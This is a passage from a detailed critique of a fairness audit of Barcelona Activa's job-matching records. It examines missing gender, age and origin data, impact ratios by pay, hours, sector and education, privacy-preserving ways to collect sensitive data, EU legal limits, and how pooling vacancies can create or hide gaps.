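A cut in the data best explains why older candidates are missing. The oldest age band in the audit is 46–55. If someone sorted candidates with a script whose last band ended at 55, everyone older would have had no band and could have dropped out of the analysis unnoticed. The label is also odd, because a 55-year-old belongs both to that band and to the group that is supposed to be absent. Another possibility is that older candidates left their age blank, which they have an obvious reason to do. Galdón-Clavell gives the share of records without gender and without country of origin, but not the share without age.

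An unedited export from the platform, with every profile, every pipeline entry and each person's date of birth, would be enough to tell the three explanations apart.

| What the export contains for people aged 55 or over | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| No profiles | They never registered |
| Profiles but no entries | Searches, employers' requirements or a software setting excluded them |
| Profiles and entries | Someone removed them while preparing the data |

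The export has to come straight from the platform, because the agency or the vendor may have removed people before handing over the file. Galdón-Clavell's team could start on its own by checking its cleaning code against the file it received. Until someone does this, the zero is a reason to investigate and does not establish age discrimination.

### Records without gender or origin

Galdón-Clavell reports that 24.0% of records lack gender. With about 497,000 records, roughly 119,000 would lack gender and 378,000 would include it. But she also reports more than 240,000 men and more than 240,000 women, over 480,000 in total, and her sector chart by sex uses 489,578 records. These figures cannot all refer to the same set of records.

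They might fit together in several ways. The 24% may be a share of people, if those who left the field blank rarely came up for a vacancy. It may be a share of a larger original file, which would have held about 654,000 entries before someone dropped the blanks. Or someone may have filled in the blanks, for example from first names or from the platform's field for Mr and Mrs.

Someone may instead have calculated the group sizes by splitting all 497,000 entries in the pool's proportions, 51.5% women and 48.5% men, which gives about 256,000 women and 241,000 men. That would be worse, because the groups would then include entries whose gender is unknown.

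A small table would clear this up. It would give the number of women, men, non-binary or other candidates, and blanks at each stage, counting both people and entries, before and after cleaning. The paper should also explain whether and how anyone filled in missing values.

Country of origin is missing from 14.5% of records. The audit plan included a comparison of candidates' region of origin with the labour force, but the results don't contain one. It would be useful, since foreign nationals were 20% of the city's registered unemployed in December 2021, although nationality differs from country of origin because many people born abroad have become Spanish. Galdón-Clavell puts the group from outside the EU at 242. Her forwarding rate of 0.077% for this group can't be based on 242 entries, because one forwarded candidate out of 242 would be 0.41%.

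### How far the blanks could move the impact ratio

Suppose an agency has 1,000 entries, and 240 of them have no gender.

| | Entries | Shortlisted | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 400 | 36 | 9.0% |
| Men | 360 | 40 | 11.1% |
| Not recorded | 240 | 29 | 12.1% |

An auditor who ignores the last row calculates an impact ratio of 0.81, just above the four-fifths benchmark. That figure is correct only if filling in the blanks would not change it. The auditor can work out how wrong it could be by filling them in with the least favourable values.

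The ratio is lowest if all 29 unrecorded people on the shortlist were men and the other 211 were women. The shortlist would then have included 36 of 611 women (5.9%) and 69 of 389 men (17.7%), a ratio of 0.33. If the 29 were women and the 211 were men, it would have included 65 of 429 women (15.2%) and 40 of 571 men (7.0%), a ratio of 2.16. The true ratio must lie between these bounds, so we cannot tell from the recorded data alone which group was shortlisted at a higher rate.

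Both extremes are far-fetched, and outside information can narrow the range. Suppose the auditor learns from the registration forms that 126 of the entries with no recorded gender belong to women and 114 to men, but not how many of each were shortlisted. The ratio must then lie between 0.47 and 1.46. If 13 of the 29 shortlisted people with no recorded gender are women, the ratio is 0.79 and the agency misses the benchmark, but one more woman among the 29 would raise it to 0.82, which meets the benchmark.

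Suppose only 15 of the 1,000 entries had no gender recorded, about the share that Barcelona's sector chart implies, and the shortlist included 47 of 518 women, 52 of 467 men and two of those 15. The ratio on recorded data would again be 0.81, but the bounds would be 0.77 and 0.87. The conflict between Barcelona's two figures therefore matters, because blanks in 1.5% of entries are a minor problem, while blanks in 24% could overturn most of the results by gender.

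An auditor can also check whether the entries with blanks differ from the rest. In the invented agency, analysts shortlisted 12.1% of the entries with blanks and 10.0% of the others, which suggests that the two sets differ somewhat. If most blanks came from one year or one registration form, the auditor could compare women and men within the other years or forms. These checks take little effort and every audit should include them, but they can't show whether women were more likely than men to leave the field empty.

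### Asking candidates and inferring gender from names

The most accurate way to fill in missing gender data is to ask candidates, because they know their own gender and a form can offer more than two options. But those who answer may differ from those who don't. Candidates who expect discrimination have the most reason not to answer, although the auditor needs their answers most.

Asking job seekers for their age and gender also shows this information to recruiters unless the platform keeps it separate. Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, decided in September 2021 to stop asking new job seekers for it so that its recruiters could not take it into account. It also removed names and photos from the search results. The change protected candidates, but it also meant that nobody could measure whether it had worked. Kaya and Bogers (2026) had to infer gender from first names when they compared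 the gender balance of recruiters' and an algorithm's selections in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*.

They took about 600,000 people who had stated their gender and counted how often each first name belonged to a woman and to a man. They then labelled everyone else with the more common gender for their name. People whose name wasn't in these counts, or who had left the name field blank, got no label.

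Kaya and Bogers tested the method by dividing the people with a known gender into ten parts and predicting the genders in each part from the other nine. The method labelled 94.5% of people. Among those, it had an F1 score of 99.25 out of 100, which combines how often a label is right with how many members of a group the method finds. It was almost equally accurate for women and men. When they repeated their analysis using only people who had stated their gender, the trends held.

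The coverage figure is less reassuring for the full CV database, because the test included only people who had filled in the gender field and had probably filled in their names too. In the full database, 41.1% of CVs had a stated gender, 36.2% had an inferred one and 22.6% had neither, so inference failed for nearly four in ten of the CVs without a stated gender.

Inferring gender from a list of first names inherently mislabels some people and leaves others out. The only labels are male and female, so a non-binary candidate gets either a wrong label or none. Rare names get no label, and names that are common among immigrants are often rare in a national list. Some names also change gender between languages. A list from Barcelona would label an Englishwoman called Joan as a man, because Joan is the Catalan form of John.

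A high overall score can hide errors concentrated in a small group. If a minority makes up 2% of candidates and the method mislabels 30% of them, those errors add only 0.6 percentage points to the overall error rate. Kaya and Bogers warn that errors may affect people from some cultures more than others, but Jobindex has no data on cultural background to check this.

Wrong labels tend to make a gap look smaller. If analysts shortlist 9% of women and 12% of men, in groups of equal size, the ratio is 0.75. If one in ten women is labelled a man and one in ten men a woman, the apparent rates become 9.3% and 11.7%, and the ratio rises to 0.79. At Jobindex's overall error rate the effect would be negligible, but it could hide a real disparity within a group whose names the method often misclassifies.

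When an agency's gender data is incomplete, inferring gender from first names is a reasonable stopgap if the auditor reports inferred and stated gender separately and gives the number of people whose gender remains unknown. Names can't replace asking people about ethnicity or disability, because a first name is a weak guide to ethnicity and gives no information about disability.

### Computing on answers that nobody can read

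A third approach collects sensitive answers but stores them in a form that neither the recruiter nor the auditor can read. *Co-designing for Compliance* (He, Baranowska and colleagues, 2026) presents such a protocol, developed within FINDHR with the Spanish job platform InfoJobs. It uses secure multi-party computation, a cryptographic method that FINDHR's toolkit for HR professionals also proposes.

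A trusted third party, such as a research centre or a non-profit organisation, collects the answers. After applying, a candidate goes to a page that this organisation runs and chooses whether to answer. Suppose a candidate enters 1, the code for a woman. The third party's software picks a random number, say 57, and adds it to the code. It sends the result, 58, to the recruiting company, keeps −57 and deletes the original answer. The two shares add up to 1, but neither reveals the answer by itself, because the software picks the random number from a huge range.

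To count how many women the company shortlisted, the two sides follow a fixed procedure that tests whether each candidate's hidden code equals 1, the code for a woman, and keeps the result hidden. The procedure multiplies each result by 1 if the company shortlisted the candidate and by 0 if it didn't, then adds the products and reveals only the total. Candidates who decline to answer get a hidden dummy code of −1, so the company can't tell who answered. The procedure leaves these candidates out of the count.

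The guarantee depends on He and colleagues' assumption that both sides follow the procedure and never combine their shares, since together they could recover every answer. The third party also briefly handles the original answer, so candidates have to trust it to delete that answer. The protocol protects the inputs, but people can still deduce information from the output. If a company's report covers a single vacancy with one non-binary candidate, the group's shortlisting rate reveals whether that person was shortlisted. A minimum group size reduces this risk.

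InfoJobs ran the system on 1,778,532 applications from 687,638 candidates, covering January to June 2024, and it finished in about 46 minutes. This showed that the calculation works at scale. However, InfoJobs acted as the third party itself and used ages and genders it already held, so the trial did not test whether candidates would give sensitive answers to an outside organisation. The age bands were under 27, 27 to 37 and over 37, so the dashboard could not have shown that people over 55 were missing.

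Even with cryptography, people can decline to answer. If members of a minority decline more often, the totals will be precise but misleading. He and colleagues recommend corrections that depend on why people declined, which the auditor usually has to guess. Jahangirirad, Kyi and Biega (2026) surveyed 833 people in Europe about such cryptographic protocols and note that little is known about how the protocols' design affects people's willingness to take part.

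A public agency would also have to change when the third party asks for consent. He and colleagues want it to ask only after candidates know their result, so that nobody feels pressure to answer. But a job seeker whom a database search never finds has no result to wait for. The agency could have the third party contact everyone in the database once a year, whether or not a search had found them.

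### What EU law allows

The legal obstacles depend on which data the auditor needs. Age and gender are ordinary personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, so the stricter rules for sensitive data don't explain the blanks in Barcelona's records. An agency still needs a lawful reason to use age and gender data and should collect no more than it needs.

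The GDPR prohibits using "special categories" of data, such as ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Country of origin is harder to classify because it can reveal ethnic origin. Explicit consent is one exception, but it must be freely given, and candidates may worry that they won't get a job if they refuse. WIDE+ (2025), a European feminist network, reports the same concern from a FINDHR conference panel. The protocol is meant to solve this by having candidates deal with a third party instead of the recruiter.

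Until 2026, the exception for detecting bias in the EU's AI Act applied to providers of high-risk systems (the companies that develop them) but not to deployers (the organisations that use them). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* replaced that exception with a new Article 4a. The changes have been in force since 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

Article 4a extends the permission to deployers, and to AI systems that are not high-risk. They may use special categories where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias that is likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to lead to unlawful discrimination. They must also meet six conditions:

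- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical measures limit reuse and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives or gains access to the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
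- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

The article allows deployers to test for bias but does not require them to. Before its adoption, He and colleagues expected the new exception to cover only training, validation and test data, which would leave out the monitoring of systems in use. The final wording for deployers contains no such limit, and the regulation's preamble refers to biases that result from deployers' own actions, so the exception seems to cover monitoring too. The text doesn't mention monitoring by name, though, so a regulator or court could still read it more narrowly.

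An agency like Barcelona Activa may not be able to rely on the permission in Article 4a, because it covers AI systems and nobody outside the vendor knows whether the audited searches used one. If the platform only matched words, Article 4a might not apply, and the agency would have to find an exception in the GDPR. A separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still going through the EU's legislative process on 1 July 2026, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

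The ban on access by other parties is also a difficulty, because an independent auditor appears to be another party. The agency could try to bring the auditor in under a contract to process data on its behalf, but the article doesn't make clear whether that is enough. It would be safer for the agency to run the auditor's code on its own computers and hand over only the totals for each group. The auditor would then need a way to check that the agency had run the right code on the complete data, such as a trial run on fictional records with a known answer.

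## What Barcelona's records show about who is shortlisted

Analysts at Barcelona Activa shortlisted women less often than men for full-time and better-paid jobs, and about as often for part-time and low-paid ones. Galdón-Clavell presents these as the audit's most reliable results. She calls a finding robust if it rests on more than 100,000 entries, compares groups within categories such as salary band, and has a p-value below 0.001, which means that chance alone would produce so large a gap less than once in a thousand times. She calls the results for non-binary candidates and for country of origin indicative, a label she uses when the group is small or she can't rule out another explanation.

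The records don't include skills or work experience, so nearly all the results could have causes other than unfair treatment, including the robust ones, which are very unlikely to be due to chance.

### Pay and working hours

| Vacancies | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under €15,000 a year | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
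| Over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

All three gaps that disadvantage women have p-values below 0.001. The ratios for mid-salary and full-time jobs are below the four-fifths benchmark, and the ratio for the best-paid jobs is slightly above it. The gap is wider in the middle salary band than in the top one, although Galdón-Clavell writes that it "concentrates where economic stakes are highest".

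She advises caution with ratios close to 0.80, and the mid-salary ratio is one of them. If that band held 100,000 entries, half of them women's, the plausible range for the ratio would run from about 0.75 to 0.82. That range leaves little doubt that analysts shortlisted women less often, but the true ratio could be above or below the benchmark.

The pay and hours categories also overlap. Barcelona Activa's 2024 rules for employers give the minimum wage as €15,876 a year for a full-time job and proportionally less for a part-time one, so under those rules only a part-time job could pay less than €15,000. The minimum was lower during the audited years, so the low band probably includes some full-time jobs. Even so, the ratios of 1.010 and 1.032 may largely describe the same vacancies, and so may 0.786 and 0.758. Galdón-Clavell counts the mid-salary gap and the full-time gap as separate disparities.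 She could have tested whether they are separate by calculating the ratio for full-time jobs within the middle salary band.

The salary figures also leave out part of the records. Analysts shortlisted 11.89% of all men's entries, but no more than 9.45% in any of the three salary bands. Since the bands cover every possible salary, some entries must have no salary recorded, and analysts must have shortlisted men at a higher rate among those. If a fifth of men's entries had no salary, analysts must have shortlisted at least 22% of them, and if half had none, at least 14%. Galdón-Clavell does not mention these entries or compare women and men among them. The agency may have often left the salary blank in the earlier years, when shortlisting rates were about twice as high as in 2022. In that case, the three bands mostly describe the later years.

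### Candidates who choose or refuse a vacancy

Galdón-Clavell argues that candidates' preferences cannot explain the full-time gap, because analysts do the matching. But candidates could apply for some vacancies themselves and turn down others the agency offered, and both choices may affect the figures.

Barcelona Activa's *Adjunt/a Direcció Gestió Projecte* (2022), an advert from the last months of the audited period, offers one full-time post at a sailing foundation for €40,000 to €45,000. Applications counted only if people made them through the linked sign-up page on the agency's TalentClue site. People chose whether to apply, and the working day, from 9:00 to 18:30, might put off a parent who has to collect children from school.

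One advert can't show how common such vacancies were, but other evidence also suggests that the records include applications. Talent Clue's *Plantillas de mensajes a candidatos*, a guide to automatic messages, uses the status *inscrito* for someone who has signed up for a vacancy. The guide appears to date from around 2018, since it mentions adapting the software to the new EU data protection rules. *Inscrito* also means "registered", which is the first status in the audited records. If Galdón-Clavell's "registered" translates *inscrito*, many of the entries may be applications. She also suggests that a growing "application volume" explains the fall in shortlisting rates, which fits poorly with her claim that candidates don't choose. Barcelona Activa now publishes all the vacancies it handles and invites job seekers to select the ones that interest them, though it may not have done so before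 2022.

Candidates whom an analyst finds through a search can also turn down the job offer. Barcelona Activa says it sends the offer to people who match the profile, and anyone who rejects it is out of that selection process. The agency doesn't say which status its staff record for a refusal. Talent Clue lists messages for candidates whom a recruiter discards by hand and for those who fail a killer question, but none for candidates who withdraw, so analysts may have recorded refusals in the same way as rejections.

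Refusals would lower the shortlisting rate if analysts shortlisted candidates only after they agreed. The agency's rules suggest this order, since Barcelona Activa tells employers that it looks for candidates who are interested and available as well as suitable. The 2024 and 2026 versions of the rules both contain this wording, but no version from the audited years is available. Refusals would also lower the rate if analysts shortlisted people first and the status "discarded" later replaced "shortlisted".

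Suppose analysts offered full-time jobs to equal shares of women and men, and 80% of the men accepted. Refusals would account for the entire gap if 61% of the women accepted. The city's employment figures suggest a smaller difference in willingness to work full-time. In Barcelona, 19.1% of women employees work part-time, compared with 10.1% of men (Barcelona Activa, 2025), and nearly half of part-time workers of both sexes do so involuntarily (Barcelona Activa, 2023). Job seekers may differ from people who already have jobs, but refusing jobs because they are full-time probably explains only part of the gap.

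Some refusals also reflect constraints rather than preferences. In the 2023 report, Barcelona Activa quotes the view that housework and care remain the main obstacle to women taking full-time jobs. A woman who declines full-time work because nobody else can look after her father isn't showing a preference for part-time work, although the analyst hasn't treated her unfairly either.

The discard rates could help test this explanation. Overall, 36.9% of women's entries and 35.4% of men's have the status "discarded". If refusals caused the full-time gap and analysts recorded them as discards, women's discard rate should be about three points higher than men's for full-time jobs and about the same for part-time ones. Galdón-Clavell had the data to check this but doesn't report the comparison. Finding the pattern wouldn't prove that women refused more often, because analysts who rejected more women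 would produce the same figures. But if women's discard rate for full-time jobs were no higher than men's, refusals would be an unlikely explanation, unless analysts recorded them in some other way.

### Sectors and the pay gap at matching

For each of 20 sectors, Galdón-Clavell compares women's share of the matched candidates with their share of the shortlist. The biggest change is in Real Estate and Architecture, where women's share drops from 27.0% to 14.6%. It also falls by 6.8 percentage points in Industrial and Metallurgy, 4.4 in Energy and 2.9 in Logistics and Trading. In Healthcare it rises by 4.9 points, from 70.7% to 75.6%. The other 15 sectors show no statistically significant change. Testing 20 sectors at the usual 5% threshold would produce about one significant result by chance, so chance alone is unlikely to explain all five.

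In Real Estate and Architecture, women made up 27.0% of the matched candidates but 14.6% of the shortlist, so their share of the shortlist was 0.54 times their share of the matches. For men, the figure was 1.17 (85.4 ÷ 73.0). Dividing 0.54 by 1.17 gives an impact ratio of 0.46, so analysts shortlisted women at less than half the men's rate. The same calculation for Healthcare gives men an impact ratio of 0.78 relative to women, below the four-fifths benchmark. Galdón-Clavell notes the rise in women's share there but doesn't report adverse impact on men.

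She correctly argues that the mix of people using the platform can't explain these shifts, because the comparison starts with people already matched to a vacancy. But refusals, differences in qualifications, or the grouping of different jobs into one sector could still explain them. The lack of a significant change in 15 sectors also doesn't establish equal treatment, since a small sector might have too few shortlisted candidates for a real gap to be statistically significant.

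The €1,147 pay gap arises before shortlisting. Vacancies matched to women offer an average minimum of €16,492 a year, 6.5% less than the €17,639 offered by those matched to men. Within sectors, the largest gaps are €2,012 in Internet and Technology, €1,994 in Engineering and Automotive, €1,727 in Art and Design, and €1,675 in Real Estate and Architecture. Women's average is lower in 15 of the 20 sectors, and the difference is statistically significant in 12, a count the abstract omits.

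Galdón-Clavell takes this as evidence that even within a sector, women's profiles "are systematically matched to lower-paying vacancies". She may be right, but she doesn't separate full-time from part-time jobs. Barcelona Activa sets minimum pay for part-time jobs in proportion to their hours, so a half-time job can pay half as much a year for the same hourly wage. Suppose full-time jobs pay €20,000 and half-time jobs €10,000, and half-time jobs make up 19% of women's entries and 10% of men's, close to the part-time shares among the city's employees. The averages would be €18,100 for women and €19,000 for men. That €900 difference is almost four-fifths of the gap the audit found, even though every job in the example pays the same hourly wage.

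Comparing within sectors doesn't solve this problem, because a shop's part-time cashiers and its full-time manager belong to the same sector. The auditor could convert all salaries to their full-time equivalent or compare only full-time vacancies. If the platform already recorded part-time pay as a full-time equivalent, working hours would not explain the gap, and the result would be stronger.

### Age and education

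Analysts shortlisted candidates aged 46 to 55 at the highest rate and those aged 16 to 25 at the lowest. Within each age group, they shortlisted women less often than men.

| Age | Impact ratio, women to men |
|---|---|
| 16–25 | 0.94 |
| 26–35 | 0.87 |
| 36–45 | 0.93 |
| 46–55 | 0.77 |

Galdón-Clavell writes that the gap widens with age, although it is narrower at 36–45 than at 26–35. She says women in the oldest group, aged 46 to 55, face a compounded disadvantage from age and sex together. Analysts shortlisted 10.4% of women's entries in this group and 13.3% of men's. The men's rate is well above the 11.89% for men of all ages, so the ratio of women's rate to men's is low partly because men of that age are shortlisted unusually often. To establish a compounded disadvantage, the audit would also have to show that women aged 46 to 55 are shortlisted less often than younger women. It doesn't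 give women's rates for the other age groups, and 10.4% may be close to the average for all women.

The discard rates by age contradict the discard rates by sex. Galdón-Clavell reports that the youngest group has the highest discard rate, about 13%, but the overall rates are 35.4% for men and 36.9% for women. These figures could agree only if at least a quarter of the entries had no recorded age and nearly all of those had been discarded. More likely, they use different definitions of "discarded" or different totals. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the claim that the youngest candidates are discarded most often is unreliable.

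The education results are also odd. Galdón-Clavell uses people with a secondary school certificate as the reference group. Seven other categories, ranging from unfinished training to postgraduate degrees, have shortlisting rates 40% to 42% lower (ratios of 0.576 to 0.600). She suggests that employers offered entry-level jobs, that candidates and vacancies were poorly matched, or that the process penalised overqualified people. But if overqualification were the problem, postgraduates should do worse than people who never finished a course, and their rates are almost the same. It seems more likely that something sets the secondary-certificate group apart. Perhaps most of its entries come from the early years, when shortlisting rates were higher, or from a recruitment programme with unusually long shortlists.

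Education could explain much of the gap between women's and men's shortlisting rates. Women make up 37% of the secondary-certificate group but 58% to 62% of several higher categories. Suppose women make up 60% of everyone outside the secondary-certificate group, and analysts shortlist those candidates at 0.59 times the rate for the secondary-certificate group, with no difference between women and men who have the same education. For women to make up 51.5% of the pool, the secondary-certificate group must account for about 37% of the entries. Women would then be shortlisted at 0.89 times the men's rate overall.

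Galdón-Clavell recognises that a penalty for education would affect women more, even if nothing in the process targeted them. Her audit plan included a comparison by sex and education together, but the results don't include it. That comparison would show whether women with a degree fare worse than men with one. If they don't, the agency should investigate why analysts shortlist so few educated candidates before it looks for bias against women. A preference for less educated candidates could still be indirect discrimination if the jobs don't justify it.

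### Indicative findings on origin and non-binary candidates

Analysts shortlisted 10.27% of entries for candidates of Spanish origin, 5.80% for those from other EU countries and 6.48% for those from outside the EU. Relative to the Spanish-origin rate, the impact ratios are 0.565 for the EU group and 0.631 for the non-EU group. Both ratios are lower at forwarding, where the rates are 0.518% for the Spanish-origin group, 0.200% for the EU group and 0.077% for the non-EU group, and the ratios are 0.386 and 0.149.

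The stated size of the non-EU group, 242, is too small to produce that forwarding rate, which requires at least 1,300 entries. It doesn't fit the shortlisting rate either, which falls between 15 out of 242 (6.20%) and 16 out of 242 (6.61%). A group that small would also be surprising in a city where the Ajuntament de Barcelona counted 363,576 foreign nationals in January 2022, 22.2% of all residents. The group is probably much larger, so the estimates may be more precise than Galdón-Clavell suggests, but nobody can judge their precision without the correct number.

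Missing data also makes the gap by origin uncertain. The shortlisting rate was 11.89% for men and at least 9.00% for women, so analysts must have shortlisted at least 10.4% of entries overall, assuming that the full-time and part-time figures cover nearly all of them. All three origin groups have lower rates than that, so the rate for the 14.5% of records without a country of origin must be higher, at least 11%. If many of those candidates came from abroad, the true gap by origin would be smaller.

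Language could also explain part of the gap. The sailing foundation's advert asks for advanced Catalan, Spanish and English, and many recent arrivals in Barcelona don't speak Catalan. The audit has no field for vacancy wording, so it can't be used to check whether a particular job really requires Catalan. Galdón-Clavell also says she could not account for the recognition of foreign qualifications.

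The forwarding figures look doubtful even for Spanish candidates. A rate of 0.518% means the agency forwarded only about one in twenty of the candidates it shortlisted, although a shortlist is meant to give the employer people to interview. Analysts may have sent most CVs without recording it, or the status may have disappeared once the employer had decided. In either case, the forwarding ratios would be a poor guide to who reached employers.

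Non-binary candidates, including those labelled "Other", account for 285 entries. Analysts shortlisted 10 of these (3.51%), compared with 11.89% of men's entries, a ratio of 0.295. At the men's rate, they would have shortlisted about 34. If the entries are independent, these numbers are compatible with a shortlisting rate between 1.7% and 6.4%, and even the upper end is only 0.54 times the men's rate. But the entries may belong to a few people who each came up many times, in which case the result could depend on a handful of CVs.

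If the agency added the non-binary option to its form late in the period, it would be fairer to compare these candidates with men in 2021 and 2022. The overall shortlisting rate had fallen to about 9% by 2022. Compared with that rate, the ratio would be 0.39, which is still a large gap but smaller than the published one.

Galdón-Clavell also reports that the agency forwarded no non-binary candidates to employers. This adds almost no evidence, because at the rate for Spanish candidates, their 285 entries would be expected to produce only 1.5 referrals, and would produce none about 23% of the time. Their discard rate, 51.9% compared with 35.4% for men, is more informative because it rests on about 148 discarded entries. Those may include candidates who refused, so the agency should find out how many did and, if many, why.

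### The trend from 2017 to 2022

The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to about 1.3 in 2022, while the overall rate fell from about 18% to about 9%. When both groups' rates fall by the same proportion, the gap in percentage points shrinks, but the impact ratio, which is one rate divided by the other, stays the same.

Galdón-Clavell doesn't give the yearly ratios, but her figures allow an estimate if the two groups are equal in size.

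| | Overall rate | Gap | Women | Men | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 18% | 6.5 points | 14.75% | 21.25% | 0.69 |
| 2022 | 9% | 1.3 points | 8.35% | 9.65% | 0.87 |

Women's relative position improved from well below the four-fifths benchmark to above it. If the ratio had stayed at 0.69, the gap in 2022 would have been about 3.3 points. The gap narrowed by 5.2 points in total. The fall in overall rates therefore accounts for roughly 3.2 of those points, and the better ratio accounts for the other 2.

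The table's 2017 figure is a less reliable starting point than it looks, because the records begin in September of that year and cover four months of it at most. If the agency was new to the platform, its first vacancies and candidates may also have been unusual. An auditor should compare the same months in each year and report the number of entries used to calculate each rate.

A better ratio also doesn't necessarily mean that analysts became fairer. In later years, the agency might have handled more part-time vacancies, where women do as well as men, or fewer vacancies in the sectors where women's share of the shortlist falls. Galdón-Clavell says the aggregated data can't distinguish a real improvement from such changes. She suggests applications grew faster than vacancies, which would lower everyone's shortlisting rate. For example, if analysts always shortlist ten people, the rate is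 18% with 55 candidates and 9% with 110.

She also notes that nobody documented retraining a model or intervening deliberately. But she had no access to the vendor's development records, so an undocumented software update remains possible. She could have narrowed down the causes by calculating the yearly ratio separately for full-time and part-time jobs and for each sector. An improvement within every group would suggest that analysts or the platform had changed how they selected people, while stable ratios would suggest that the mix of jobs had changed.

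The full-time ratio of 0.758 is a five-year average. The gap was larger in the early years than at the end, so the average may overstate the gap in 2022. It is an even weaker guide to how the agency shortlists now.

### Does overall parity hide the disparities?

The paper's central claim is that equal outcomes overall hide unequal outcomes in particular groups and kinds of job. Women make up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, and the difference is not statistically significant. Galdón-Clavell argues that an auditor who checked only these totals would judge the system fair and miss five disparities: the shortlisting gaps for mid-salary jobs, for full-time jobs and for women aged 46 to 55, the pay gap within sectors, and the absence of anyone aged 55 or over.

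The hiring result is weaker evidence of parity than this suggests. The shares imply an impact ratio of (49.8 ÷ 51.5) ÷ (50.2 ÷ 48.5), or 0.93, so women's hiring rate was about 7% lower than men's. The audit doesn't state the number of hires, but it was probably no more than about 3,300, because with more, a difference of 1.7 percentage points would have been statistically significant under a standard test. With 3,000 hires, the data would be compatible with any ratio from about 0.87 to 1.00. The result passes the four-fifths benchmark, but it doesn't establish that women and men had equal chances.

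Three of the five disparities concern shortlisting, and the other two concern which vacancies candidates are matched to and who is in the pool. None concerns hiring. Galdón-Clavell compares overall hiring with shortlisting within categories, which changes both the outcome and the level of detail, so the comparison can't show which change revealed the disparities.

An audit of overall shortlisting rates alone would have found a gap between women and men. Analysts shortlisted women less often than men in every age group, and less often overall in both 2017 and 2022. The figures for working hours also suggest a gap. Women's combined rate for full-time and part-time jobs could equal men's only if about nine in ten of women's entries were for part-time jobs. If the proportion was a third, women's rate was about 10.0% and the ratio of their rate to men's was roughly 0.85, which would have passed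 the four-fifths benchmark.

The breakdowns do help to locate the gap by showing that it is absent from part-time and low-paid jobs, which the overall ratio can't show. The sector results are a better example of disparities hidden by totals, because women's share of the shortlist falls sharply in Real Estate and Architecture but rises in Healthcare, and these changes partly cancel out in a combined figure.

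The audit would need hiring rates for the same categories, such as women's and men's rates for full-time jobs, to show that overall parity in hiring hides disparities within those categories. Galdón-Clavell reports that age groups differ less in hiring than in shortlisting. Women and men may also differ less in hiring, but the agency did not systematically collect employers' decisions, so its hiring figures may be incomplete.

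The audit does support the narrower conclusion that hiring totals can be nearly equal even when shortlisting is unequal, so an agency that checks only who gets the job can miss a gap in its own staff's decisions. An agency can change how its analysts shortlist far more easily than it can change how employers hire.

### The case for continuous monitoring

Galdón-Clavell uses the trend to argue that periodic audits are not enough. An audit in 2017 would have found a large gap and one in 2022 a small gap, but neither would have shown whether the gap was growing or shrinking. She recommends continuous monitoring, with set procedures for reviewing any disparity that passes a threshold. Article 72 of the EU's AI Act already requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after they go on the market. But she points out that providers can't do this alone, because the deploying organisation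 generates much of the necessary data, including who was shortlisted.

The trend is a good reason to measure more than once, but yearly figures were enough to reveal it, so it doesn't show that an agency needs constant measurement. Results also fluctuate more when checks are frequent, because each check covers fewer entries. Barcelona's records average about 8,000 entries a month. With equal numbers of women and men and a shortlisting rate of 10%, chance can easily shift a single month's gap by 1.3 percentage points in either direction, which is as large as the gap in 2022. The margin is about 0.75 points for a quarter and 0.4 for a year. All of these margins are wider where the same people appear repeatedly.

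Breaking the figures down into smaller groups makes false alarms more common. An agency that tested 20 sectors every quarter at the 5% level would get about four false alarms a year even if its analysts treated women and men identically. A sensible approach would be to calculate the overall ratio each quarter and the ratios by hours, pay and sector once a year, and to open a review when a gap persists.

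The agency should track the impact ratio as well as the gap in percentage points, and report how many entries lack a salary, age or country of origin. It should also record refusals separately from rejections. If it doesn't, it could respond to a fall in women's shortlisting rate by retraining its analysts when women are in fact turning down jobs because the working day ends at 18:30.

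## Pooled figures, single vacancies and statistical significance

An analyst chooses among the people considered for one vacancy at a time. To find out whether analysts choose women and men at the same rate, an auditor therefore has to compare people considered for the same vacancy. A quarterly or yearly ratio combines many vacancies, including those for receptionists and forklift drivers, whose candidates do not compete with each other. Galdón-Clavell compares women and men within salary bands, sectors and working hours, which is closer to a comparison within vacancies than an overall rate is. But each category still combines many vacancies, and she reports no comparison within single ones.

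### When pooling creates a gap, reverses it or hides it

Suppose an agency fills two jobs and shortlists ten people for each. The ratio is the women's rate divided by the men's.

| | Women considered | Women shortlisted | Men considered | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receptionist | 160 | 8 (5%) | 40 | 2 (5%) | 1.00 |
| Forklift driver | 10 | 2 (20%) | 40 | 8 (20%) | 1.00 |
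| Both jobs | 170 | 10 (5.9%) | 80 | 10 (12.5%) | 0.47 |

The analyst shortlisted women and men at the same rate within each job, but the pooled ratio of women's rate to men's is far below the four-fifths benchmark. This is because nearly all the women were candidates for the receptionist job, where 200 people competed for ten places, while half of the men were candidates for the forklift job, where only 50 people competed for ten places.

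A pooled ratio can even suggest that women are at a disadvantage when they have the higher shortlisting rate for every job. If the analyst had shortlisted nine women and one man as receptionists, and three women and seven men as drivers, women would have had the higher rate for both jobs, but the pooled ratio would still be 0.71. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

Pooling can also hide unequal treatment. Here each job has equal numbers of women and men:

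| | Women considered | Women shortlisted | Men considered | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receptionist | 100 | 15 (15%) | 100 | 5 (5%) | 3.00 |
| Forklift driver | 100 | 5 (5%) | 100 | 15 (15%) | 0.33 |
| Both jobs | 200 | 20 (10%) | 200 | 20 (10%) | 1.00 |

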